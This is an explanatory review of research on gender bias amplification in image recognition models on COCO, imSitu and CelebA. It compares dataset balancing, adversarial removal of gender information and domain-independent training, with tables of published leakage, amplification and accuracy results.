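With α = 2, no object can appear more than twice as often with one gender as with the other, and α = 1 requires exact equality. The researchers made versions with α set to 3, 2 and 1, but on COCO the lowest value they reached was 1.08, which would allow 54 men for every 50 women. Tokas and colleagues, who later worked from the released data, could satisfy strict equality for only 12 of the objects.

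The constraint also applies to each label separately. Handbags and umbrellas may each appear equally often with men and women, while images that contain both still show mostly women. The attacker receives the whole list of labels and can use such combinations. The labels of the "balanced" COCO leak slightly more than 50%, as one would expect from these combinations and the remaining 8%.

### What balancing changed

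| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,600 |
| Dataset leakage at the model's F1 (%) | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
| Model leakage (%) | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 score | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

(The image count for balanced imSitu is that of the balanced set which Tokas and colleagues drew from the released data.)

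Before any flipping, the COCO labels leaked gender 67.72% of the time in the original data and 53.15% in the balanced data. Balancing therefore reduced label leakage as intended, but models trained on the balanced data still leaked gender 63.22% of the time. As α went from 3 to 1, dataset leakage fell faster than model leakage, though the gap between them hardly changed.

Balancing the data meant discarding images, but it did reduce the total amount of gender information in the model's predictions. Model leakage fell by about seven points on COCO, though by only two on imSitu. The amount by which model leakage exceeded leakage from the labels stayed the same.

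The table also does not show that balancing made amplification worse. On COCO, amplification rose by 0.44 points, but the estimate of model leakage for the original data alone has an uncertainty of ±0.36. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because in the example commands that Wang and colleagues released, the five rounds of measurement rerun the attacker against one trained recognition model and so leave out the variation from retraining that model.

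The label flipping affects the result, but leaving it out strengthens the paper's case. When the predictions are compared with the unaltered labels, the excess leakage on COCO is 2.74 points before balancing and 10.07 after it. Random flips lowered the leakage from the original labels by about seven points but barely changed it for the balanced labels, because those had almost no association left to weaken. The excess did not shrink after balancing, with or without the flips.

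A more serious weakness is that the balanced models had much less data to learn from. The COCO training set lost 73% of its images, and F1 fell by 10.86 points (6.17 on imSitu). Wang and colleagues do not report a model trained on a random, still imbalanced sample of 6,156 COCO images, so the table does not separate the effect of balancing from the effect of shrinking the data. It is unclear whether the smaller dataset raised or lowered the measured amplification. A model with too few images of forks may rely more on kitchens and clothing, which would raise amplification and hide a real benefit of balance. It will also make more mistakes unrelated to gender, which would lower model leakage. Training on the random sample would have been easy, and it would tell us more than another attacker design.

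Wang and colleagues also tested Reducing Bias Amplification, a method from Zhao and colleagues that adjusts a model's predictions to keep the gender ratio for each label close to the ratio in the training data. It was no more effective at closing the gap than balancing the training data. When applied to a model that predicted both objects and gender, it raised amplification from 12.85 to 13.15 points by Wang and colleagues' measure.

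### The proposed explanation

Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is unlabelled features, like the unrecorded aprons in the invented cooking photographs. If such a feature occurs more often with one gender and also helps to predict a label, the model will use it, and its predictions will contain information about gender.

Their illustration is children in pictures of cooking. To see how it works, take a dataset with perfect joint balance, in which nobody has recorded whether a child is present (the numbers are invented):

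| | Images | With a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 20 |
| Women not cooking | 100 | 30 |
| Men not cooking | 100 | 10 |

A rule based on gender now does no better than guessing, but a rule based on whether a child is present does. Of the 120 images with a child, 80 show cooking, so a model that predicts "cooking" exactly when it detects a child is right on 240 of the 400 images. Training rewards this rule only because its accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

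Such a model predicts "cooking" for 90 of the 200 women (45%) and 30 of the 200 men (15%). Its predictions reproduce the stereotype and fail demographic parity, even though the labels are perfectly balanced and the model has no access to gender. They also fail equalized odds, because the model correctly identifies 60% of the women who are cooking but only 20% of the men who are, and it wrongly flags 30% of the women who are not cooking and 10% of the men who are not.

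The leakage measure detects this. An attacker that guesses "woman" when the model predicts cooking and "man" when it does not is right for 90 women and 170 men, or 65% of the images. From the true labels it can do no better than 50%, even if some of them are flipped at random. Amplification is therefore 15 points, even though the dataset's label counts are balanced.

The explanation requires both associations. If children appeared in 45% of the women's images and 15% of the men's, whether or not anyone was cooking, a child would still help to predict gender but no longer cooking, so training would not lead the model to use it. The men's and women's photographs must therefore differ in features that also help with the task.

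### How much of the explanation has support

Within the limits above, the experiment showed directly that balancing the labels does not remove the excess leakage, but it did not test why. Wang and colleagues did not identify which features caused the leakage in the balanced data, and they did not label one, balance it as well, and check whether leakage fell. Children in kitchens are an illustration, and nobody has shown that they account for any of the ten points on COCO.

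The paper gives some evidence about where in the picture the information lies. Wang and colleagues hid the people in the original, unbalanced COCO images as a comparison for their adversarial method, which they offered as the better remedy. Blacking out faces reduced amplification only from 9.93 points to 9.29, while blacking out each person's whole outline reduced it to 5.96. An outline can still show long hair or a skirt, but 5.29 points remained even when they covered the entire rectangle around each person. On imSitu, covering the rectangle cut amplification from 20.47 points to 10.08.

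So a good part of the excess seems to come from the person's appearance, such as clothes and hair, and about half of it remains when the person is covered. These shares are rough, because a model that can't use the person may rely more on the surroundings, and covering the rectangle also removed nearby objects and lowered F1 by nearly 12 points. Still, the result fits the explanation fairly well, since COCO's object labels cover neither hairstyles nor most of the background.

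Later work supports the premise that such features carry information about gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) trained classifiers to predict gender from one isolated aspect of an image. On a version of COCO with gender labels, the classifiers that used colour, objects or background reached accuracies between 56.3% and 76.3%, where chance is 50%, while lighting alone gave 51.0%. A balanced label table omits features such as colour and background. These results show that the features correlate with gender, but not whether a model trained to recognise objects uses them.

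Tokas and colleagues trained a network to predict gender on their COCO set with 12 balanced objects, then estimated how much each part of the image contributed to its answer. Pixels outside the person contributed 45.7% when the person was fully visible and 49.3% when a rectangle hid the person. In one example, as they covered more of the person, the network's answer came to depend on skis and ski poles. They conclude that models pick up bias from unlabelled objects even when the labelled ones are balanced.

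That is suggestive, but it does not confirm the 2019 explanation. The network's task was to predict gender, so any background clue to gender was useful, whereas such a clue is useful to an object recogniser only if it also helps with objects. COCO also has a label for skis, which counted as unlabelled here only because they were not among the 12 objects in the set. The data could therefore have been balanced for skis, though this would have left fewer images.

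It is easier to test whether the mechanism is possible, because a researcher can plant the unrecorded feature. Schrouff and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5. They added coloured noise at the top and a green cross in one of two corners, and made both correlate with the answer. They then jointly balanced the data by the colour of the noise, treating the cross as unrecorded. The network was 76.9% accurate on data like its training set, but only 64.7% accurate when neither mark was correlated with the answer. Balancing the noise colour did not stop the network from relying on the cross. Photographs of people contain subtler and far more numerous cues, and nobody knows their strength in advance, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not how much of the leakage in COCO it explains.

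Some of the leakage may instead come from pretraining, because the ResNet-50s were trained on ImageNet before the balanced datasets and may have retained associations from it. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested how far such associations carry over. They trained one network to classify gender in celebrity photographs and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, then trained each further on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. For four of the 11, including earrings and bags under the eyes, the network first trained on gender ended up with a larger gap in false positives between women and men than any of the others.

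More data in the later stage removed the difference. About 512 images were enough for earrings, but bags under the eyes, which are harder to recognise and more strongly associated with gender, took about 4,096. The balanced COCO had 6,156 images for all of its objects, and many objects would have appeared in only a few hundred. A network pretrained on ImageNet is a much milder starting point than one trained only on gender, so the effect in the 2019 experiment may have been small. But any effect would have been harder to overcome after balancing, which left the model with about a quarter of the photographs to learn from.

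## The view that features correlated with the protected attribute should be removed

If clothing, kitchens or children in the images reveal gender and affect a model's predictions, balancing the labelled objects does not remove those features. The alternative is to stop the model from using any feature that reveals gender, whether or not it is labelled. Like joint balancing, this requires a gender label for each training image, but nobody has to identify those features in advance.

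In some models, researchers can instead delete suspect features by name. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of human-readable concepts, then predicts the label from those scores. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports that deleting the gender-biased concepts and retraining such a model did not make it fairer. Training the model against a network trained to recover gender worked better, but lowered accuracy by 0.7% to 1.3%. Perhaps the remaining concepts still revealed gender in combination, which checking each concept separately would miss.

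### How adversarial debiasing works

Adversarial debiasing trains two networks against each other. The predictor is the recognition model. The critic receives the predictor's representation of image i, written hᵢ, and guesses the recorded gender, gᵢ. Training adjusts the critic's weights to lower

Σ L(c(hᵢ), gᵢ)

where c(hᵢ) is the critic's guess and L is the loss function, here cross-entropy. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to lower

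Σ [L(p(Xᵢ), Yᵢ) − λ L(c(hᵢ), gᵢ)]

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the labels Yᵢ from the image Xᵢ. The second is the critic's loss with a minus sign, so the predictor's total falls when the critic does worse. This step keeps the critic's weights fixed, so only changes to the predictor, including its representation, can lower the total.

The weight λ sets how much task performance the predictor gives up to hide gender. Suppose the critic gives the correct gender a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. If the representation dropped the cue the critic relies on, the critic could only guess, and its loss would rise to 0.69. This would lower the predictor's total loss by 0.58λ. If the cue also helps to recognise forks, and dropping it raises the task loss by 0.2, the predictor should drop it when λ is 1 but keep it when λ is 0.1.

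In the 2019 experiments, Wang and colleagues first trained the model's classification layers normally until those layers stopped improving. They next trained the critic by itself, because an untrained critic can't usefully indicate where the gender information is, and then trained the two together. Because 71% of the people in the COCO training images are men, the critic could have done well by always guessing "man", so every batch contained equal numbers of men and women.

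On unbalanced data, the two terms of the predictor's loss conflict. If the representation contained no information about gender, the predictions would satisfy demographic parity, which rules out a perfect model whenever the true rates differ between genders. Forcing the representation to be the same for groups that differ can itself create bias.

### The 2019 results

Wang and colleagues tried removal at three points in the ResNet-50: the input image, a middle layer, and the last convolutional layer, close to where the network makes its prediction. For the input image, an extra network masked parts of the picture, often faces or clothing, before the classifier received it. An additional loss term kept the masked picture close to the original. The table also includes the tests in which they blurred or blacked out the people.

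| | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 | 19.78 | 37.29 |
| People blurred | 8.20 | 50.26 | – | – |
| People's outlines blacked out | 5.96 | 48.72 | – | – |
| Rectangles around people blacked out | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| Adversarial removal, image | 8.02 | 52.82 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
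| Adversarial removal, middle layer | 6.54 | 51.08 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Adversarial removal, last convolutional layer | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |

Removing gender information at the last convolutional layer reduced bias amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.21 and 2.26 points. Blacking out rectangles over people left more amplification and reduced F1 far more. The critic can also target gender information in the background, which a mask over the person leaves intact, while the task loss preserves the information used to recognise objects.

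Removal may have worked best at the later layer because few layers remain after it. After removal at the image or the middle layer, the many remaining layers can still combine weak leftover cues to recover gender. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Because mistakes also reduce leakage, Wang and colleagues checked whether removal did better than making the model less accurate. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the original model's representation and measured how far amplification and F1 fell. Adversarial removal was the only method that consistently left less amplification than noise did at the same F1. The loss in F1 from adversarial removal was spread fairly evenly across objects and activities. In the version of the COCO model that predicts gender as well as objects, removal reduced amplification from 12.85 to 4.81 points.

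### Removal and balancing together

Removal also worked on the balanced datasets:

| | COCO: model leakage (%) | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: model leakage (%) | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Balancing | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| Removal | 64.92 | 4.57 | 52.54 | 62.65 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
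| Both | 54.91 | 2.51 | 38.98 | 57.49 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

(Removal here means removal at the last convolutional layer.)

Balancing the data and removing gender-correlated features act on different sources of gender information. On COCO, removal alone left slightly more total leakage than balancing alone, because the labels in the unbalanced data are correlated with gender and an accurate model has to reproduce them. Balancing removes most of that correlation, and feature removal then eliminates much of the leakage from unlabelled features. With both, an attacker could recover gender from the predictions on COCO only 54.91% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

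On COCO, removal lowered the balanced model's F1 by another 3.91 points, but most of the total loss of 14.77 points came from discarding images to balance the data. Adding balancing to removal is a poor trade-off if the only aim is to reduce amplification, since it lowers amplification by a further 2.06 points but F1 by 13.56. The case for using both is much stronger if the aim is for predictions to reveal as little about gender as possible, or if the data can be balanced by adding new photographs instead of discarding existing ones.

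### Whether the attribute is really gone

Elazar and Goldberg found that a protected attribute can remain in a representation even when the critic can do no better than guess it. In their experiments on tweets, the critic's accuracy at recovering the writer's race from a sentiment model fell to 49.0%. They then froze the model and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Without removal, the figure had been 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information, but much less than the critic's score implied.

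One likely reason is that the critic is trained on a representation that changes at every step, and the predictor only has to defeat the critic in its current state. An attacker trained afterwards works on a fixed representation and can be trained for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the model hid race only in the training tweets it had memorised, but attackers could recover the attributes from the training tweets too.

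Strengthening the critic only partly helped. Using five critics reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn its main task. Raising λ to 5 also prevented it from learning the sentiment task. Larger critics sometimes helped with gender or age, but never with race. More recently, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reported that a classifier trained after adversarial training could still recover attributes, though in most cases less accurately as the adversarial term grew stronger.

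Removal can also be incomplete with images. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to recognise gender in UTKFace, a set of about 23,000 face photographs. To remove information about race, they trained the network against a critic that tried to recover it. A new attacker then identified race correctly 62.18% of the time without removal and 53.28% with it, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Accuracy on gender hardly changed (90.38% against 90.15%). Increasing the weight on removal made race easier to recover, possibly because the critic's term dominated training.

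Song and Shmatikov then built a stronger attack. They trained a separate network to recognise race, and learned a transformation that made the censored representations approximate that network's representations. An attacker using the transformed representations identified race correctly 59.38% of the time, which undid about two thirds of the removal. They also tested a different removal method, which limits the statistical information that the representation carries about race. The stronger attack reached only 54.31% against this method, but accuracy on gender fell to 88.15%.

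Part of the recovered information has little to do with bias in the training labels. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in UTKFace. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, an attacker could still recover race from its representations of a mixed test set about 61% to 62% of the time. A critic could not have prevented this, because the training data contained only one race. The network had apparently learned general facial features that help distinguish races as well as genders.

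The objection weakens the 2019 results less than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues also trained new attackers after the removal, so the amplification of 4.57 points on COCO already includes whatever those attackers could recover. But they gave the attackers only the model's predictions, so gender may well have remained recoverable from the representation. That matters if someone later reuses the representation for another task, because a new prediction layer could use gender information that the original layer did not.

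Some newer methods edit a trained model's representations instead of retraining the model. The simplest remove only the information a linear classifier could use, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the attribute afterwards. It calls complete removal largely an open problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports progress on text, tested with classifiers trained after the removal. On representations of short biographies, at about the same level of gender erasure, its method kept accuracy at predicting professions roughly 13 to 18 points higher than rival methods did, without using profession labels during the removal.

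### BAdd: adding the attribute during training

In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) give the model the misleading attribute during training so that the model doesn't need to learn it. They argue that a penalty such as the critic's comes too late, because it corrects a bias that ordinary training keeps reintroducing. Most images fit the association in the data, so when a few exceptions push the model away from relying on the attribute, the loss on the majority rises and the next batches push the model back.

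BAdd breaks this cycle in three steps:

1. Train a separate network to recognise the misleading attribute, or encode the attribute's labels directly, to get a list of numbers b.
2. Train the main model with b added to its representation h, so that the last layer predicts the label from h + b. The images that fit the association are now easy to classify from b, so their loss is low and they hardly affect h. The exceptions drive the learning instead.
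3. Drop b and retrain only the last layer, using h alone.

Sarridis and colleagues tested BAdd on seven benchmarks. In one, each digit has its own background colour in 99.9% of the training images. When the colours no longer matched the digits, an ordinary model was 11.8% accurate, compared with 91.7% for BAdd. The gains on real faces were smaller. In CelebA, more than 80% of the women but almost none of the men wear lipstick, so a gender classifier can use lipstick as a shortcut. BAdd raised accuracy on people who go against that association, such as men wearing lipstick, from 91.1% to 95.1%. For heavy makeup, the figure rose from 86.7% to 92.7%.

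Here gender is the label and lipstick is the misleading feature, the reverse of COCO. The researchers also knew which feature to add. BAdd would probably do little about the problem that the 2019 paper described. In a jointly balanced dataset, gender by itself does not help to predict "cooking", so children in the picture remain just as useful for predicting that label after gender is added. Sarridis and colleagues expect a model to ignore b as noise when the attribute does not help to predict the label. Adding b for children would work, but only if somebody had labelled the children or had a classifier for them.

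An independent test also gave mixed results. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) measured how much a model's predictions differed from the true test labels in how often each gender appeared with features such as lipstick. On COCO, where the task was to predict gender and the misleading features were sports and kitchen objects, BAdd reduced the average discrepancy from 0.84 to 0.15. On CelebA, BAdd increased the discrepancy from 0.37 to 1.39, even though it again improved accuracy on people who don't fit the association. The score counts discrepancies in either direction, so BAdd may have overcorrected instead of amplifying the stereotype. Dwivedi and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which scored 0.10 on COCO and 0.35 on CelebA.

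### A method that does not need the protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing requires gender labels, which are often missing and which some countries restrict. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, use other attributes as stand-ins. To build a fairer necktie detector, for example, they first train an ordinary one and measure how much its accuracy varies across the values of every other labelled attribute except gender and age. They choose the attribute across which accuracy varies most, and sometimes a second that is statistically independent of the first.

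The chosen attributes, combined with whether the person wears a necktie, divide the images into clusters. A single attribute, such as having a big nose, gives four clusters. One loss function pulls the representations within each cluster together and pushes the clusters apart, while a second discourages the network from learning redundant features. New layers then learn to predict the necktie from these representations. If a chosen attribute correlates with gender, the method should help men and women without using their gender labels.

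On CelebA, the gap in necktie accuracy between men and women fell from 17.96 points to 8.40 with two stand-ins for gender, and to 8.61 when the same procedure used real gender labels. But the ordinary model was a very weak baseline. Its accuracies (81.97% for men and 99.93% for women) were identical to those of a rival debiasing method, as they would be if both had predicted "no tie" for everyone. Majumdar and colleagues confirm that their ordinary model failed in this way when detecting fringes in another dataset, LFWA. A model that always predicts "no tie" is wrong more often about men because more men wear ties. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to detect ties at all.

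The result for big noses in LFWA is more informative, because the ordinary model and the rival method scored differently. The gap between men and women fell from 2.73 points to 1.07 with one stand-in, and overall accuracy rose from 77.35% to 82.76%. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether gender could still be recovered from the representation. Their method may even make gender easier to recover, because it separates people by attributes that can correlate with gender.

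### Comparison under equal tuning

Almost any remedy can look good against a weak baseline, so Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, gave every method, including ordinary training, between 100 and 200 tuning runs on each of seven datasets. Four contain photographs of people, two contain images of skin disease, and the last is Waterbirds. The benchmark does not include BAdd, the 2019 version of adversarial debiasing, or Majumdar and colleagues' method. Its main adversarial method is LAFTR, which also trains a representation against a network that learns to recover the protected attribute.

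Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The table counts the datasets on which four of them did better, using accuracy for most datasets and AUROC for skin disease:

| | Smaller gap between groups | Higher overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling (balancing) | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| LAFTR (adversarial removal) | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| FSCL (aligning groups within each label) | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
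| RandAugment (random changes to images) | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

These counts are rough, because some of the differences are only a few hundredths of a point. LAFTR did best on Facet, a collection of photographs of people, where it reduced the gap from 4.31 to 2.82 points and raised accuracy from 67.55% to 70.74%. It widened the gap from 4.11 to 6.18 points on one of the skin disease datasets.

FSCL also changes the representation, but it trains the network to represent people with the same label similarly, whatever their group. This may suit the task better than hiding the group altogether, since it leaves real differences between labels intact. Tan and colleagues recommend first trying RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts and otherwise alters the training images and needs no group labels. It usually did not shrink the gap between groups, but the worse-served group did better on six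 datasets and about the same on the seventh.

The benchmark does not contradict the 2019 results, because it measures differences in performance and prediction rates between groups, not leakage or amplification. LAFTR may have made its predictions less revealing of group membership without making them equally accurate across groups. Wang and colleagues did not report whether removal narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women.

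Tan and colleagues also found it easier to improve both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds than on the datasets of people. They warn that benchmarks with an artificial shortcut, such as a background, can make a method look more effective than it is. BAdd's largest gains were on coloured digits, so the warning applies to those gains too.

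## The view that models should keep group information and correct for it

Adversarial removal works only if a network can drop the features that reveal gender while keeping those its task requires. Meister, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) that this is largely infeasible for everyday photographs because cues to gender are everywhere, including in the objects and scenes the model has to recognise. They recommend letting the model keep information about gender and correcting for its effects.

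### Cues to gender throughout the picture

Meister and colleagues trained networks to predict the recorded gender of the people in COCO and OpenImages, another large photograph collection, after hiding part of each picture. If a network still succeeds, the visible part must contain cues to gender. The researchers used gender recognition only to find these cues and do not endorse it as an application.

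Their measure, AUC (also called AUROC), is how often the network gives a random image of a woman a higher "female" score than a random image of a man, with 50% as chance. Because 69% of the COCO images show men, a network could reach 69% accuracy by always answering "man", but this would not raise its AUC.

| What the classifier received | COCO: AUC (%) | OpenImages: AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4 | 81.1 |
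| Person only, on a black background | 92.7 | – |
| Image with the face covered | 92.0 | 79.8 |
| Image with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6 | – |
| List of the labelled objects | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Person's silhouette only | 74.8 | – |
| Image with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 | – |
| Size and position of the rectangle only | 58.0 | 62.2 |
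| Average colour of the image | 58.0 | 59.1 |

The average colour is just three numbers, for red, green and blue. It probably predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. The women therefore also appear larger, filling 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for men. When the researchers scaled all the poses in COCO to the same size and centred them, the AUC for body points fell from 64.8% to 58.0%, so about half of that signal came from size and position. The poses that the classifier rated most male were small and active, and those it rated most female were large and still.

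The objects most predictive of men were skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those most predictive of women were hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears. But the signal does not depend on a few stereotyped objects. A classifier given only 10 randomly chosen objects of COCO's 80 had an AUC of 58.0%, and one given 30 had an AUC of 66.8%. Deleting the most gendered objects would therefore leave many weaker cues.

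Some of these cues are common to both collections. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other had AUCs of 76.4% and 91.2% on whole images. With a rectangle over the person, the AUCs were 57.9% and 60.7%, compared with 63.3% and 70.7% when training and test images came from the same collection. Part of the background signal is therefore specific to each dataset. Pretraining does not explain the results, since a network pretrained on images without people still reached 68.6% on COCO with the person covered.

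Balancing the numbers of men and women in COCO made almost no difference. The AUC was 93.3% for whole images and 69.4% with the rectangle. This is expected because the ratio of men to women does not by itself affect AUC, and removing some of the men does not change how the remaining pictures look. The check covered only group balance, but joint balance would not necessarily change colours, poses or sizes either.

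Meister and colleagues caution that a correlated feature might not affect a model trained for another task, such as recognising objects, and that even if it does, it might not harm anyone. They want developers to decide, together with the people affected, which features are acceptable in each application.

### What adversarial removal erased

Meister and colleagues also tested the version of adversarial removal from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that masks parts of the input image. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% were in the background, and it erased 20.4% of all background pixels. The COCO objects it most often affected included trains, buses and horses, probably because people were riding them or standing close by. Meister and colleagues conclude that such methods inevitably discard information the task needs.

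The first figure is less damning than it sounds because background fills most of a typical photograph. If people take up about 15% of the picture, the two percentages imply that the method erased roughly a third of the person and a fifth of the background. It did erase proportionally more of the people than the background, but the difference was much smaller than one would expect given the method's purpose.

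In the 2019 experiments, the most effective version also lowered F1 only slightly. It worked on the last convolutional layer, erased no pixels, and cut amplification by more than half. Meister and colleagues therefore have a strong argument against removing every trace of gender, but a weaker one against reducing its influence on predictions.

### Fairness through awareness

The alternative takes its name from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper criticised "fairness through blindness", which ignores the protected attribute, because other data can encode the same information. Deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile does not hide a man's sexual orientation if his friendships reveal it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, makes the same point about home addresses, which can stand in for other personal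 characteristics.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues did not mean awareness of groups, however. They meant awareness of how similar two individuals are for the task in question. If d(x, y) is the distance between individuals x and y, and M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives x each possible outcome, fairness requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The hard part is agreeing on the distances, and Tan and colleagues left this kind of fairness out of their benchmark partly because similarity between people is hard to specify for images. In computer vision, "awareness" has come to mean something simpler: the model uses group labels in training, and a later step corrects for the group.

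*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that treating groups differently is sometimes right. It gives the example of medicine, where models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities. It proposes measuring both whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and whether it avoids doing so when it shouldn't.

### Separate classifiers for each group

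Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, proposed training a separate classifier for each group. In their example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly but in opposite directions, so a positive value means "yes" in the majority group and "no" in the minority. The most accurate single linear classifier that ignores group gets everyone in the majority right and everyone in the minority wrong. Adding group membership as an input does not solve the problem, because the classifier still multiplies the feature by the same weight for everyone. No single linear classifier can do better than chance on both groups at once, but two separate ones can classify everyone correctly.

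A deep network is much less constrained because its layers can learn to use a feature differently for different people. The example applies most directly to the last layer, which is linear.

Separate classifiers also let the developer choose how to trade accuracy against equality. For each group, the procedure trains several classifiers that give different numbers of positive predictions. It then picks the combination with the lowest joint loss, for example

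λ × (share of wrong predictions) + (1 − λ) × (differences between groups in positive predictions).

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only equality counts, to 1, where only accuracy does. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues warn that a poor choice of joint loss could lead to deliberate discrimination. They tested the procedure on 47 datasets, and performance improved much more often than it declined. But these were not image datasets, and the tests used an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of the protected attribute.

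### Domain-independent training

With a separate image network for each group, each network would learn from only part of the data. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) therefore compared ways to keep one shared network and handle the groups at the end.

One way is to predict label and group together, such as "woman cooking", and then divide each probability by how common that combination was in training:

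corrected score = P(label, group | image) / P(label, group)

In the invented dataset of 400 photographs, 37.5% show women cooking and 12.5% show women not cooking. Suppose the model gives a new photograph a 60% probability of "woman cooking" and 40% of "woman not cooking". Dividing each probability by that group's share of the dataset gives corrected scores of 1.6 and 3.2, which changes the answer to "not cooking". Knowing only that the photograph showed a woman, the model would have given "cooking" a probability of 75%, so the lower figure of 60% means that the rest of the picture was evidence against cooking.

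Their preferred method, domain-independent training, gives the shared network one prediction layer per group. An image of a woman updates the shared network and the women's layer, and an image of a man updates the shared network and the men's layer. For a new image, the model adds up the scores from both layers and picks the label y with the highest total:

Σ s(y, d, x), summed over the groups d

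where s(y, d, x) is the score that group d's layer gives label y for image x. Nobody has to know the new person's gender.

Adding the two layers' scores cancels the association between gender and label. Gender is the same in every image used to train the women's layer, so it can't help distinguish cooking from not cooking. The layer does learn that 75% of the women are cooking, which gives a score of about +1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) when there is no other evidence. The men's layer learns that 25% of the men are cooking, which gives about −1.1. These scores add up to zero, so the prediction depends on the rest of the image.

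Wang, Qinami and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10S, a set of 50,000 small images of ten kinds of object and animal. Five classes are 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and the other five are the reverse. Half of all the images are in colour, so the set has group balance but not joint balance. An ordinary network trained on it classified colour images with 89.0% accuracy. A network trained only on greyscale images classified them with 93.0% accuracy, so the misleading association between colour and class reduced accuracy more than a complete lack of colour images in training.

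They then turned to CelebA, where networks had to recognise attributes such as smiling. They weighted the test images so that each attribute counted equally for men and women, which penalises a model that relies on gender.

| | CIFAR-10S: accuracy (%) | CelebA: mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial removal | 83.8 to 84.1 | 71.9 |
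| Label and group together | 90.3 | 73.8 |
| Separate layers, using only the person's or image's own | 88.9 | 73.8 |
| Domain-independent training | 92.0 | 76.3 |

(CIFAR-10S has two versions of adversarial removal. The correction for common combinations is part of the fourth method on CIFAR-10S but not on CelebA.)

Adversarial removal did worst on both datasets, and a further test suggests why. The researchers trained a network only on colour images, so it had no reason to associate colour with any class. A simple classifier could still use the network's representations to tell colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy. If features that help recognise objects also reveal colour, hiding colour will damage them. This supports the argument of Meister and colleagues, though the 2019 leakage experiments found a much smaller drop in performance on COCO, where the test data had the same skew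 as the training data.

Domain-independent training clearly performed best on CIFAR-10S, but plain oversampling did better on the real photographs in CelebA. Wang, Qinami and colleagues say they expected this, because CelebA is large and its gender skew is moderate, so repeated images cause less overfitting. When they replaced the greyscale images in CIFAR-10S with pictures from ImageNet, oversampling fell to 78.6%, below ordinary training (79.4%), while domain-independent training reached 83.5%. On CelebA, domain-independent training helped most with the most skewed attributes, and always helped when at least 80% of the people with an attribute were of one gender. With less skew, the harm from giving each layer fewer examples could outweigh the benefit.

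Small datasets are a weakness of the method. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) tested it on a reduced version of CIFAR-10S and found that its bias score rose by 575%, but only from 0.004 to about 0.03. The drop in accuracy on colour images was more serious, from 92.4% with the full dataset to 59.25%.

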